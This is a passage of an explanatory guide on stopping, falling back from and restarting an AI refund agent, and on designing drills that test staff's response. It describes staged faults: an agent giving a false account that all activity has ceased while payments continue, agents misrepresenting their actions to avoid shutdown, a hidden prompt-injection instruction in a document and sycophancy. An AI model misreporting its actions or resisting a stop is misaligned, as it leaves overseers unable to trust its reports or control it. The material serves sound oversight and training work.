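One proposal would require chemical plants to prove they can run for 24 to 72 hours without AI. Operators would have to reach stable manual control within a set time, perhaps 30 minutes, and then stay within safety and quality limits. This is a better requirement than a line in a manual about human control, because a test can show whether the plant meets it.

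The length of the test can change the result. In the refund example, the retailer would pass a 24-hour test because the wait would reach only about a day. After 72 hours, the wait would be three and a quarter days, and the retailer would break its promise. A longer test also includes the night shift and shows whether the plan depends on two or three people who would have to stop to sleep.

There are good reasons not to apply the proposal everywhere. Running a hazardous plant by hand as a test could cause an accident. Many plants also have separate safety systems that can shut them down without the AI, and a safe shutdown may be a better fallback than three days of manual operation. Such a plant could test its staff in a simulator or on one unit. A retailer could run the full test on its refund service, where the risk is small.

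Even 72 hours may be too short, since customers went without Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks when Anthropic withdrew it in June 2026. Over 19 days, twelve people handling refunds in order of arrival would build up a backlog of almost 12,000. For an outage of that length, the retailer needs a second tested model as well as trained staff.

### Sorting out unfinished cases

An override leaves some cases half done. Before staff or a restarted agent work on them, someone has to establish which actions are complete, which are reversible, and which must not be repeated. That person should use the payment company's ledger and the saved copy of the queue.

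The 175 approvals from the morning of the policy fault fall into four groups. The 43 undecided claims make a fifth:

| Cases | What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 120 valid refunds | Paid | Close them; never pay again |
| 30 late refunds ($1,800) | Paid by mistake | Decide whether to ask for the money back |
| 20 valid refunds | On hold | Release each one once |
| 5 late refunds ($300) | On hold | Cancel, unless a letter has promised the money |
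| 43 claims | Undecided | Decide them under the corrected policy |

The operator can cancel a queued payout, but she can't reverse a completed payment without help from the customer or the payment company, and she can't unsend a letter. If five customers have read that their money is coming, the retailer might reasonably pay the $300 and keep their goodwill. It might also write off the $1,800, since chasing 30 customers who did nothing wrong would take time that staff could spend on valid claims.

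Refunds with an unknown outcome need the most care. A request may time out after the payment company has accepted it, so a missing confirmation doesn't mean the refund failed. Staff should treat the refund as possibly paid and not retry it until the payment company confirms that it has neither paid it nor accepted it for payment. When they retry, they should reuse the original reference so that any duplicate is easy to find. Only one person or program should have permission to pay a given group of cases, or a clerk and a restarted agent could both pay the same refund.

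Restoring the orders database to 08:59 would make all of this harder. It would undo the agent's entries but not its payments, so at least 150 paid claims would look unpaid. When money has already moved, staff should usually correct the records one at a time and keep the originals.

### Conditions for return

The agent should return to service only when it meets four conditions:

1. Independent records confirm the cause.
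2. The fix has passed a test on a copy of the workflow, using the kind of case that went wrong as well as ordinary ones.
3. Staff restore the agent's powers in steps, with a check at each step.
4. A named person approves each step in writing, after an engineer has reviewed the evidence.

The first condition could keep a useful service offline for weeks, since some faults are very hard to explain. In 2025, Anthropic took more than five weeks from the start of its first fault to announce that it had found the causes. A reasonable exception is to return to an earlier version with a good record, as OpenAI did, provided independent records show the fault has gone. If no such version exists, the agent can recommend decisions while people approve every payout.

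The GPT-4o case also shows why the second condition mentions the kind of case that went wrong. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Passing the same tests again would have been poor evidence of a repair. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when the measurements look good.

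For the refund agent, the steps might be:

| Step | What the agent may do | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide copies of claims, with no effect on customers | Staff compare 300 decisions with their own, including at least 50 on late claims, and find no errors by the agent |
| 2 | Recommend payouts, which staff approve one at a time | A full day with no wrong recommendation |
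| 3 | Pay up to $100 per claim and 25 claims an hour | Two days with no errors in a random sample |
| 4 | Work normally, with daily sampling | None |

The first step adds little work, because staff are deciding those claims anyway. If the agent still made errors in 1% of cases, there would be only about a 5% chance of finding none in 300 decisions. A 1% error rate could still mean 12 wrong payouts a day, so the sampling continues after step 4.

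Step 2 brings most of the relief. If an approval takes three minutes, twelve people can check 1,920 payouts a day. That covers the usual 1,200 and reduces the backlog by 720, so 1,872 waiting refunds would take 2.6 days to clear. Managers therefore have little reason to rush to step 3. Staff should also read a sample of the claims that the agent marks for refusal, because wrongly refused claims never appear in the payment queue.

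The hourly limit in step 3 matters most if a backlog remains. Without it, the agent could pay out more than $100,000 in its first hour back, and an alarm on the number of payouts would be hard to interpret because everyone would expect a surge. The approval rate is a better guide, provided the waiting claims are a normal mixture. If the approval rate stays above 85% for 15 minutes, ordinary software should automatically return the agent to step 2, and the named manager should have to approve step 3 again.

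## Designing drills that prepare people for real faults

The retailer now has a procedure for stopping its refund workflow, a fallback, and conditions for restarting. The person on call still has to carry all this out at night, possibly for the first time. A drill can prepare her, but only if its format tests the right things and the staged fault is as hard to recognise as a real one.

### Four formats

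| Format | What people do | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion around a table | Talk through a written scenario | Missing contacts, disputes over authority | Whether anyone can log in, how long each step takes |
| Walk-through of the controls | Open every record and control, but change nothing | Expired passwords, outdated instructions | Whether the controls work, whether people choose the right one |
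| Exercise on a test copy | Handle a staged fault on a workflow that can't pay anyone | Mistakes in diagnosis, steps in the wrong order | Differences between the copy and the live service |
| Limited exercise in live service | Use one real control for a short time | Hidden dependencies, slow responses from other companies | Faults that are too dangerous to stage |

In 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran a four-hour discussion exercise in which more than 50 AI experts from government and industry worked through a simulated security incident involving an AI system and practised sharing information about it. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. A discussion is a suitable way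 to test the playbook, which covers who should share information with whom, but it can't show whether any of those companies could cut off a runaway agent in ten minutes.

OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies in the first exercise. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, said that such collaborations help the company develop and deploy AI safely. Microsoft's Bret Arsenault said that practising response scenarios drives learning. Both comments were made for a press release, and neither mentions anything that went wrong. Data on how often OpenAI's staff meet their new 30-minute limit for ruling out a severe alert would be more informative.

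Google's disaster tests are at the other extreme, because they interrupt live systems. One simulated an earthquake that took down a data centre near the company's headquarters. According to Network Computing, some engineers had set up their systems to switch over to workstations in the Mountain View offices, but the simulated earthquake also disabled the authentication system, so the workstations were inaccessible. A discussion would probably have missed this, because the engineers would have said in good faith that they had a backup.

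O'Reilly credits the programme's founders with observing that an emergency is much easier to analyse when it isn't real. But even live tests leave gaps. Kripa Krishnan, who led the programme, said Hurricane Sandy corrected many of Google's assumptions.

The retailer should start with the drills that take the least time and the fewest people. A walk-through can find an expired password in an hour without assembling five people. Once the walk-through goes smoothly, the operator can practise diagnosis on a test copy. After that, she might hold the real payout queue for ten minutes on a quiet afternoon to check that the hold works, which would delay about eight payouts.

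### Predictable practice

A drill can use realistic equipment and still be too easy. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, summarises a study in which Steve Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched their training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar circumstances. The press release gives no error rates, so it isn't clear how much worse they did.

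Geven attributes this to standard drills, which give pilots no practice in recognising an emergency in its various forms. The retailer's drills could easily have the same flaw. If a drill begins with "the refund agent is making duplicate payments", the operator practises the stop procedure but not the harder task of working out what a vague message from the bank means.

Dutch researchers tested a remedy with 20 airline pilots in a simulator. Each pilot spent about half an hour practising flying a light twin-engined aircraft with a failed engine or a failed rudder. Ten knew in advance which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. For this second group, the researchers mixed up the order of the failures and varied the timing, the wind and the side affected.

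Both groups then flew a new route on which one engine lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. The varied group had taken longer to identify failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the training by how smoothly it went might have preferred predictable practice.

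The study also tested the pilots on a surprise unrelated to the practice, an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low, and the two groups did about equally well. Varied practice seems to have improved the pilots' understanding of engine and rudder failures without making them better at handling surprises in general. So the retailer can't expect drills about bad policy documents to prepare anyone for a stolen credential. The groups were also small, and because the researchers tested the pilots soon after the practice, the study can't show how long the benefit lasts.

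### Practice with an unreliable aid

An operator of an AI workflow also has to know when to doubt an automated diagnosis. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, studied this with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When an automated aid detected a fault, it raised an alarm, diagnosed the cause and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs.

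The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For about half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the main test, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar simulation with 88 students. Half saw the aid give a false diagnosis early in the session, and all 88 faced one at the end.

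| Mistake in the test | Students who had only had a warning | Students who had also seen the aid fail |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Missed the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed a false diagnosis, after earlier *missed alarms* | About 74% | About 74% |
| Followed a false diagnosis, after an earlier *false diagnosis* | 20% | 5% |

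The warning alone did little to prevent the first missed fault. Students seem to have learned more from a single missed alarm during the test than from the warning, because the miss rate in the group without earlier experience fell from 80% to 22%. But experience of missed alarms didn't help students question a false diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues reported the reverse in an earlier experiment, where false diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent.

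Reichenbach and colleagues also looked at why 11 students followed the final false diagnosis. Six hadn't checked all the relevant data. Four had opened everything they needed but couldn't correctly recall what it showed. One knew the data contradicted the aid but followed the aid anyway. Telling students to check the data would have addressed only the first problem.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias, which affects experts as well as novices. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, since 5% of the students with relevant experience still followed the false diagnosis. Training people to doubt the agent therefore doesn't justify dropping the second approval for a restart.

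### Applying the results to AI workflows

Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* that "if this happens, do that" checklists can't cover the growing number of states an automated aircraft can be in. They extend the argument to everyone who uses increasingly autonomous systems. It seems at least as strong for AI workflows, because the refund workflow changed four times in the seven hours before the policy fault, whereas a pilot can usually expect the same aircraft as last week.

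In other ways the operator's job is easier than a pilot's. She can hold the payout queue within a minute and then think, while a pilot has to keep flying. Surprise may therefore do less damage during a refund fault, provided she remembers to hold the queue first.

The aid experiments are closer to her work, but the aid gave only a short diagnosis of one of a few known faults. A refund agent can write several persuasive paragraphs and answer follow-up questions, which may make a false account harder to resist, although these experiments didn't test that. The participants were also students with a few hours' training, and the longest session in the second study lasted about two hours. The results give good reason to choose one design over another, but they don't show how much a drill will reduce mistakes at the retailer.

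### Choosing and staging the fault

The first few drills can be predictable. All 18 pilots handled the emergencies they had trained for, and a new operator needs to learn the stop procedure before anyone complicates it. After that, the organisers should vary the cause while keeping the opening much the same. Each of these drills could begin with a message from the bank about an unusual run of refunds:

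| Staged cause | Evidence | Where a memorised response fails |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged refund policy | The text that the harness supplied with each claim | Restoring last week's harness changes nothing |
| Second agent repeats completed payments | The same payout reference twice in the ledger | Holding the queue doesn't stop them |
| Thief with a stolen payment credential | Payouts with no request at the gateway | Ending both agents doesn't stop them |
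| Genuine product recall | Many valid claims for the same product | A long stop delays refunds that customers are owed |

The recall belongs in the set because staff could otherwise pass every drill by stopping everything and leaving it stopped. A short hold would still be a sensible response to the bank's message, but the drill tests whether the operator can then find the innocent explanation and release the payouts.

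The organisers should also keep the time secret. Staff might know that a drill will take place within the next two months, but not on which day. Everything Sysadmin's *Weathering the Unexpected by Kripa Krishnan, Google* (2012) reports that Google gives its own teams little or no notice. According to a study published by EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, surprised pilots may discard procedures they know well and do the first thing that comes to mind. A surprised refund operator may well ask the agent what happened. The organisers won't find out whether she would do so if she knows the drill is at four o'clock and has spent the afternoon rereading the instructions.

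Events during the drill can add pressure. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a simulator scenario in which a crew left a holding pattern with about 55 minutes of fuel and then had to abandon the landing because of a landing-gear warning. At the retailer, a colleague playing a director could phone just as the operator opens the ledger and ask whether customers' money is safe.

Each drill should also take away one thing people rely on, such as the dashboard, the internal chat system, the usual login service or the most experienced engineer. If the organisers remove several at once, they may not be able to tell which one mattered. The person running the drill needs another way to reach everyone in case a real emergency happens during it.

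In most early drills, the operator should work without the suspect model. She may not question the refund agent, the second agent or any assistant that repeats their output. This makes the drill harder than a real fault, where she could reasonably use the agent's account as a lead. The restriction is worthwhile because people get little practice at finding answers in the records if they can get them in seconds by asking. Once they can manage without the agent, the organisers can let them question it again and have it give a false account.

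### A false account from the agent

Drills that remove the agent test different skills from drills in which it misleads people. In a process-control simulation, researchers found that a wrong answer from a previously reliable aid reduced accuracy much more than losing the aid altogether, when operators know they have to find the answer themselves.

The organisers should write the model's false account in advance, because a live model might answer correctly or give each participant a different answer, which would make their results hard to compare. The account should be fluent and mostly true, with one false claim that would change what the operator does next and that an independent record contradicts.

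For the duplicate-payment drill, the account might read: "Refund R-2042 was paid twice after a false failure report. I have paused the queue and cancelled all remaining retries, so no further payments will be made." The duplicate is real and the queue is paused. But the second agent still has two retries on its job list, and the test ledger shows a new payment one minute after the message.

An operator who checks only the queue will find that the agent described it correctly, and may then accept the rest of the agent's account. To pass, she has to separate the account into claims, check each one, and find the new payment or the unfinished retries. The organisers should ask her to write down what each record shows. A log showing that she opened the ledger isn't enough, because four students in the spacecraft study looked at the right data without taking it in.

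In some drills, the agent's account should be completely correct. If it were always false, people could pass by rejecting it unread, and they would wrongly learn that real agents' accounts are always false. If two out of four accounts are correct, someone who rejects them all judges only two correctly, and someone who guesses on each has a one in 16 chance of judging all four correctly.

The students' results are also a reason to run a separate drill in which the monitoring software raises no alert. Staff might first learn of the problem from a customer's phone call. Practice with false accounts may not make them any more likely to check the ledger when the software shows no fault.

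After a drill, participants need to find out where the model's account was wrong and which record would have shown the error. Otherwise, an operator who accepted a false account has practised making that mistake. In the spacecraft simulation, the alarm stayed red after a mistaken repair, so students could see that the aid had misled them.

### Errors planted in everyday advice

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, by Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, proposes a related way to test people for over-reliance during their ordinary work. The paper defines over-reliance as following an AI's advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. In a reliance drill, an investigator secretly makes the AI's advice worse and checks whether the user notices. The investigator can edit the advice by hand or instruct the model to make a convincing mistake.

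In the main example, an AI system drafts doctors' emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small medical error. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the software blocks the email and alerts her. Doctors can suspend the drills when dealing with something urgent.

A reliance drill tests whether someone notices a problem when she has no reason to expect one. The false account in an override drill tests whether an operator who already knows something is wrong checks the account before acting on it. The retailer needs both skills, because staff who approve the agent's recommendations one at a time could miss a fault for days, and the operator can't respond to a fault that nobody has reported.

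The retailer could plant one wrong recommendation in every thousand during live payout approvals and have software block the payment if staff accept it. At 1,200 payouts a day, that is about 36 planted errors a month. If twelve people share the work equally, each meets about one every ten shifts. A clerk who misses one error in five would still pass a single test 80% of the time, so one result is weak evidence of how well she catches errors. The monthly total could give a useful estimate of how many real errors the team misses, if the planted ones resemble real ones.

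Hunter and colleagues compare reliance drills with the fake scam emails many companies use to test staff. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, partly because a scam email appears to come from a stranger, while a reliance drill tampers with a tool the employer has asked people to use. Staff may resent that more. They also warn that frequent testing could make people anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or push them towards outside AI tools that don't have drills. They recommend explaining the results to participants and starting with a simple warning for those who miss an error.

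The paper proposes a randomised trial but reports no results. At least 150 medical students would answer difficult multiple-choice questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. That would be a good first test of whether reliance drills reduce over-reliance, but a trial of overrides would have to give operators different kinds of drill and then surprise them all with the same new fault.

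### Revoking access halfway through a task

Proposals from late 2026 focus on whether an organisation can stop its agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a stand-down drill, in which the organisation orders an agent to stop, then checks that it has lost access and stopped acting. The article says the drill should include agents working as a team, because testing them individually can miss what they do together. That is a reasonable lesson from the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents cooperated.

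The article is less convincing when it says that organisations should withhold access until they are sure an agent will obey an order to stop. No number of successful drills can establish that, and an agent that obeys today may not obey after an update. The check on access is more useful because it applies whether or not the agent obeys.

Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, gives a more detailed version for internet providers. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a pending message to a supplier and a queued change to a customer's account. Halfway through, someone withdraws the agent's permission. Staff then check independently, without accepting a green light on a dashboard as proof, whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials became invalid, the delegated tasks ended and the logs recorded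 it all.

The timing matters because an idle agent may have no queued or delegated work. Suppose the retailer starts its test copy at 14:00 with an empty queue and the normal rate of 50 simulated payouts an hour. When the operator revokes the first agent's credential at 14:20, about 17 payouts are waiting. If the revocation doesn't affect the queue, those payouts will leave between shortly after 14:30 and about 14:50, so observers who stop watching at 14:25 will wrongly record a success.

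If a cautious engineer ran this whole procedure alone, it would be a test of the controls. To make it a drill, the organisers should have the person on call do the revoking without telling her what is in the queue. They could also give the second agent a retry due an hour later and see whether she waits for it before declaring a verified stop.

Tsipursky suggests a second test, which hides an instruction in a document that the agent has to summarise, for example one presented as new company policy. The retailer could add this as another cause in its set of staged faults. Both articles are opinion pieces, and neither reports results from a stand-down drill. Tsipursky also runs a consultancy called Disaster Avoidance Experts. The proposal is still worth adopting because it takes little effort to try on a test copy and a failure would be easy to see.

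### Keeping the exercise safe

A drill can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. A participant who mistakes a staged theft for a real one may ask the payment company to freeze the retailer's whole account. She may also assume that a real theft is part of the drill and wait for the next scripted event while money is being stolen.

One person, the controller, should therefore do nothing during the drill except watch for trouble. Everyone involved needs an agreed phrase that means "this is real", and the controller ends the drill when anyone uses it. A real alarm always takes priority over the drill. The payment company and the duty manager should know about the drill in advance, even if the operator doesn't.

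Staged faults should stay on the test copy, with credentials that can't move real money. In live service, the organisers can give people false information, but they shouldn't damage the real policy document. They should set a limit in advance, such as ten minutes or ten delayed payouts, and make sure someone other than the participant can lift the hold. Some systems are too dangerous for any planted error in live use. Hunter and colleagues give nuclear command as an example and would confine such drills to a separate training environment.

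After a drill, the organisers have to remove everything they planted, including any false account of events in the workflow's memory. They also need to label test entries in the logs clearly so that an investigator doesn't mistake them for evidence. If the participant changed a password or blocked an account, someone has to check that the real controls have been restored.

### Cost and frequency

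Google's live exercises require a dedicated group. Business Insider describes a team of ten engineers who break things on purpose. A retailer can do something useful with much less. Suppose a drill on a test copy takes ten hours of staff time, including preparation, at $60 an hour. Four drills a year would cost

4 × 10 × $60 = $2,400.

The earlier example assumed a serious fault on one night in 200, or about 1.8 faults a year, with losses of $2,500 an hour. The four drills would pay for themselves if they shortened the response to each fault by about 32 minutes. That seems possible for a team that has never practised and less likely for one that already responds in 20 minutes. The calculation leaves out rare faults that cost far more, which are probably the best reason to practise.

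A company can run four drills a year and still have individuals who go more than a year without practice. If six people share the night duty and each drill involves one of them, each gets a turn every 18 months. Giving everyone two turns a year would take twelve drills and cost $7,200. To cover that cost, each fault would have to end about 95 minutes sooner. The retailer could save money by reusing one test copy and asking participants not to discuss the fault until everyone has had a turn.

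The experiments don't show how often people need to practise. In the spacecraft study, students who saw the aid fail early were still checking its diagnoses thoroughly about two hours later, even though their trust in it had largely recovered. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the effect would last six months. Google holds its main event once a year. For the retailer, a reasonable starting point is a walk-through every month, a drill on the test copy for each person twice a year and a limited live exercise once a year. A new model, harness or payment provider should prompt an extra session, because people may otherwise practise on a workflow that no longer exists. Staff who no longer decide claims by hand also need to practise doing so, but this doesn't require a staged emergency.

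### Theatre and scripts

Sceptics can fairly object that drills are often staged to go well. Managers choose a fault the team can handle, everyone follows the instructions, and good teamwork is praised in the report. This leaves the organisation more confident but no better prepared.

The best protection is to let people fail drills. Someone outside the refund team should choose the fault, and the organisers should decide beforehand what counts as a stop, based on the test ledger rather than the participants' impressions. If a team passes four drills in a row, the next one should be harder. Managers also have to pay to fix the problems that drills reveal. If the night operator can't open the payment ledger in two consecutive drills, the problem lies with the retailer's managers, and a third drill won't solve it.

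Blaming operators for poor results would turn the drills back into staged performances. An operator who expects a poor result to affect her pay will try to find out the drill date in advance, and her colleagues will probably help her. The retailer should use individual results to decide what practice someone needs, and should treat a mistake that several people make as a likely fault in the procedure.

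The other common objection is that drills teach people one script, which they then apply to the wrong emergency. The pilots' results suggest that this is a real danger when drills are predictable. But scripts are still useful for the first response. Closing both payment routes is a good first move against a damaged policy, repeated retries or a stolen credential, and an operator should know those steps by heart so that she doesn't have to invent them when she's tired. She then has to work out from the records each time what happened and whether the agent's explanation is true.

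## One drill from alarm to review

In this invented drill, the retailer stages a fault on a test copy of its refund workflow. The copy handles made-up claims at the usual rate of 50 payouts an hour and can't move real money. The second agent keeps paying refunds that customers have already received. Because it has its own credential, it can continue after the operator stops the main agent, which decides claims.

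### Setting up the drill

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide by Grance and colleagues divides exercise staff into four roles. A director has overall charge, controllers manage events, data collectors record what participants do, and simulators play the people and organisations that aren't taking part.

The retailer can run the exercise with three people. The controller also acts as director and ends the exercise. The data collector notes the time of every action. The simulator delivers the injects and plays the bank and the payment company. Grance and colleagues want simulators to respond as the real organisation would, so if someone asks the payment company to suspend a credential, the simulator will ask which one.

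The two participants are the operator on call and the duty manager. They have their usual instructions, accounts and phones, and they know the workflow's normal figures. The only information they receive about the fault is an email from the bank: "We are seeing an unusual run of refunds from your account. Please check."

The usual ban on questioning the agents applies, but the participants may read messages that the agents send unprompted.

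Before the drill, an engineer loads the second agent's job list with 60 refunds that the test payment service has paid but reported as failed. The agent starts paying them again 12 minutes before the alarm, at about one every 72 seconds, so the list will last until 60 minutes after the alarm.

The drill also ends at minute 60. Grance and colleagues let the director finish early once the participants have met all the objectives, but here an operator who declared a stop too soon would realise her mistake when the exercise continued. The controller therefore ends it early only if someone uses the agreed phrase for a real emergency.

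### Minute by minute

| Minute | Event | Refunds paid twice so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bank's email arrives | 10 |
| 4 | The operator opens the payment ledger and sees the same payout references twice | 13 |
| 9 | She disables the payout tool for the main agent and holds the queue | 17 |
| 14 | She orders a stop and ends the main agent's process; the dashboard turns green | 22 |
| 15 | A message from the second agent's account says that "all activity has ceased" | 22 |
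| 20 | The duty manager sends out a state statement | 27 |
| 27 | The operator reopens the ledger and finds ten payouts since minute 14 | 32 |
| 31 | The last payout leaves, and the payment company suspends the second agent's credential | 36 |
| 34 | After two refused attempts appear in the ledger, she ends the second agent's process | 36 |
| 44 | Ten minutes have passed with no action in any record, and she declares a verified stop | 36 |

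The response went wrong at minute 4, although the operator had quickly opened the right record. The ledger identifies the credential behind each payment by a long code. All the duplicates had the second agent's code, but she didn't recognise it and assumed the main agent was approving claims twice. Holding the queue and stopping the main agent were sensible precautions, but the duplicates continued at the same rate.

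The dashboard turned green because the main agent's process had ended and the queue was releasing nothing, but it had no information about payments that bypassed the queue. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* warns that a quiet dashboard can suggest a problem has ended while connected services are still processing earlier instructions.

The organisers wrote the message that arrived at minute 15, which read, "The refund agent has stopped and the payout queue is on hold. All activity has ceased." The first sentence was true, which made the second easier to believe. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents may misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown, but the drill doesn't depend on that motive, because an agent that knew only about the main agent's shutdown could plausibly write the same thing. The operator might have wondered how the second agent could send a message if all activity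 had ceased.

She found the continuing payments partly by luck. At minute 26 the simulator phoned, posing as the bank, and asked for a list of the affected refunds, so she reopened the ledger to make one. If the call had come 13 minutes later, about 11 more payouts might have gone out before she looked. Organisers who want to compare two drills therefore have to make such calls at the same minute in both. The tracking form that Grance and colleagues recommend helps because it records the scheduled and actual time of each inject.

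Suspending the credential took another four minutes, because the payment company asked for its code and the operator had to search for it. Four payouts left in that time. Altogether, the 17 minutes between the apparent stop and the last payout let through

17 × 50 / 60 ≈ 14 payouts, or $840.

### The statement at minute 20

The duty manager used the usual six fields. The bracketed numbers mark each claim about the workflow, and the reviewers added the last column afterwards.

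| Field | Statement at minute 20 | Source given | Reviewers' check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing now | (1) The main agent isn't running. (2) No refunds are leaving. | Dashboard, minute 14; agent's message, minute 15 | 1 confirmed; **2 false** |
| Done | (3) By minute 4, 13 refunds had gone out twice, (4) costing $780. | Payment ledger, minute 4 | Both confirmed |
| Can still do | (5) The main agent can't request payouts. | Gateway settings, minute 9 | Confirmed |
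| Pending | (6) The queue is on hold, with (7) 25 payouts (8) worth $1,500. | Queue, minute 19 | All confirmed |
| Unknown | Why were refunds paid twice? Can the second agent still pay? | Operator to check by minute 40 | |
| Next decision | Whether to tell customers that the problem is over | Duty manager, by minute 30 | |

Five more duplicate refunds had gone out between the apparent stop and the statement, so claim 2 was false when the duty manager wrote it. According to the data collector's notes, the duty manager read "all activity has ceased" in the team's chat at minute 16, looked at the dashboard, saw green and wrote that no refunds were leaving. He believed he had checked the message against a second source, but the dashboard covered only the main agent and the queue, not the second agent.

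He could have found the error without opening another record. Two rows of the statement contradict each other, because nobody can be sure that refunds have stopped without knowing whether the second agent can still pay. The deadlines were also in the wrong order. His decision about what to tell customers was due at minute 30, ten minutes before the operator was due to find out whether the second agent could still pay.

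### Measuring the response

Grance and colleagues advise organisers to fix the evaluation criteria before the exercise and give data collectors forms that match them. The retailer uses five measures:

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first independent record | From the alarm until someone opens a record that the agents can't alter | 4 − 0 | 4 minutes |
| Time to restriction | From the alarm until someone removes any of the workflow's powers | 9 − 0 | 9 minutes |
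| Time to verified stop | From the alarm until every listed record has shown no action for the longest retry wait | 34 + 10 − 0 | 44 minutes |
| Actions after the stop order | Payouts in the ledger after the operator orders a stop | 36 − 22 | 14 payouts |
| Confirmed share of the statement | Claims that independent records confirm, divided by all claims | 7 / 8 | 88% |

The organisers set the longest retry wait on the test copy to ten minutes so the drill would fit into an hour. If the live agent can wait an hour before a retry, verifying the same response would take 94 minutes.

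The time to verified stop is the most important of the three times because it alone depends on the whole workflow having stopped. Suppose another team takes 8 minutes to open the ledger and 14 to impose its first restriction, which suspends the second agent's credential. That team is slower on both early measures but saves $840. The retailer also can't safely tell customers the problem is over, or start repairing the workflow, until it has verified the stop.

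A drawback of this measure is that ten of the 44 minutes are a fixed wait. A team that cut the wait to improve its score would only make its verification worse. The review should therefore also give the time of the last payout, minute 31, which shows when the loss ended.

A team that knows the measures can game all of them. It can open the ledger immediately without reading it, so the data collector should stop the clock only when someone writes down a relevant fact from it. The team can also impose a meaningless restriction, such as a $10,000 payout cap. A stricter rule would count only restrictions that affect the faulty payments. Under that rule, the time to restriction for the team in this drill would have been 31 minutes instead of 9, which is a fairer measure of what happened.

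Delaying the stop order makes the number of actions after it look better. If the operator had waited until minute 30, only one payout would have followed the order. Reviewers should therefore also count every duplicate since the alarm. In this drill there were 26, totaling $1,560.

Padding the statement with 12 more true but trivial claims would have raised its confirmed share to 19 out of 20, or 95%, with the same dangerous error in it. Omissions don't lower the share either, so leaving out the 33 retries still on the second agent's job list didn't lower the statement's score. The organisers can list in advance the facts that a statement has to cover, and report separately whether "doing now" was correct.

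A team could game even the time to verified stop. It could watch fewer records, which is why the organisers choose the list. It could also shut down everything it can reach in the first minute, including services unrelated to refunds, so the data collector should record what healthy work the team interrupted and for how long.

Participants' own impressions are a poor substitute for these figures. The NIST guide includes a sample form on which people rate their readiness from "Not Prepared" to "Extremely Prepared", and at minute 20 this team would probably have given itself a good rating.

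### The review

*After-Action Findings and Corrective Actions*, a training page from the US emergency management agency FEMA, advises holding the review immediately after an exercise and including everyone who took part. An immediate review helps preserve memories, but people think poorly after a night drill. The retailer can spend 15 minutes collecting notes and explaining which sentence of the message was false, then hold the full review the next afternoon.

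The Texas State Office of Risk Management's *Continuity Council AAR Quick Guide* (2025) calls for at least three lessons and at least three things that went well. Three things went well in this drill: the operator opened an independent record within four minutes, neither participant questioned the agents, and the operator treated the refused attempts as a sign that something was still running. The review should record these so that nobody removes a useful habit while fixing the rest.

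Published guidance varies in how firmly it assigns the follow-up work. In the sample report from Grance and colleagues, each observation comes with a recommendation, and the plan's coordinator "might assign action items" later. AFDO's *RRT Manual Chpt 14 After Action Reviews 2025* (2025), from a US association of food and drug officials, is stricter, and wants a responsible party and a timeframe for every corrective action. The National Academies reproduce a real example from a 2013 emergency exercise at Lakeland Linder Regional Airport, with columns for the corrective action, the responsible agency, a contact, and the start and completion dates. The retailer needs one more column, for the drill that will show whether the change works:

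| Finding | Change | Owner and deadline | Repeat drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator didn't recognise the second agent's credential in the ledger, and later lost four minutes finding its code | Put the codes, the agents they belong to and the payment company's emergency number on the night instruction card; make closing both payment routes its first two steps | Operations manager, one week | Same fault, different operator, and an opening call from a customer; she passes if no payout follows the stop order |
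| The dashboard turned green while refunds were leaving | Take the status from the payment company's ledger, and count every online refund and refused attempt, whichever credential the sender used | Monitoring engineer, one month | Payouts from a forgotten test copy with a third credential; the dashboard passes if it doesn't turn green, and the operator if she finds the copy |
| The state statement repeated an agent's unchecked claim | Require a ledger check less than five minutes old for any claim that payments have stopped, and have a second person confirm it | Duty manager, one week | Two drills, one with a true message from the agent and one with a false one; the team passes if it judges both correctly from the ledger |

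The operator missed the code, but none of the findings is that she should have been more careful. A tired person can't be expected to recognise a long string of characters, and the next operator would probably miss it too. The changes deliberately overlap, so if the new card fails and someone again forgets the second agent, the ledger check should reveal the payments within minutes.

The drill couldn't show whether open sessions would survive the suspension, because the test payment service checked the credential on every request. So the card should also remind the operator to have the payment company close the agent's sessions.

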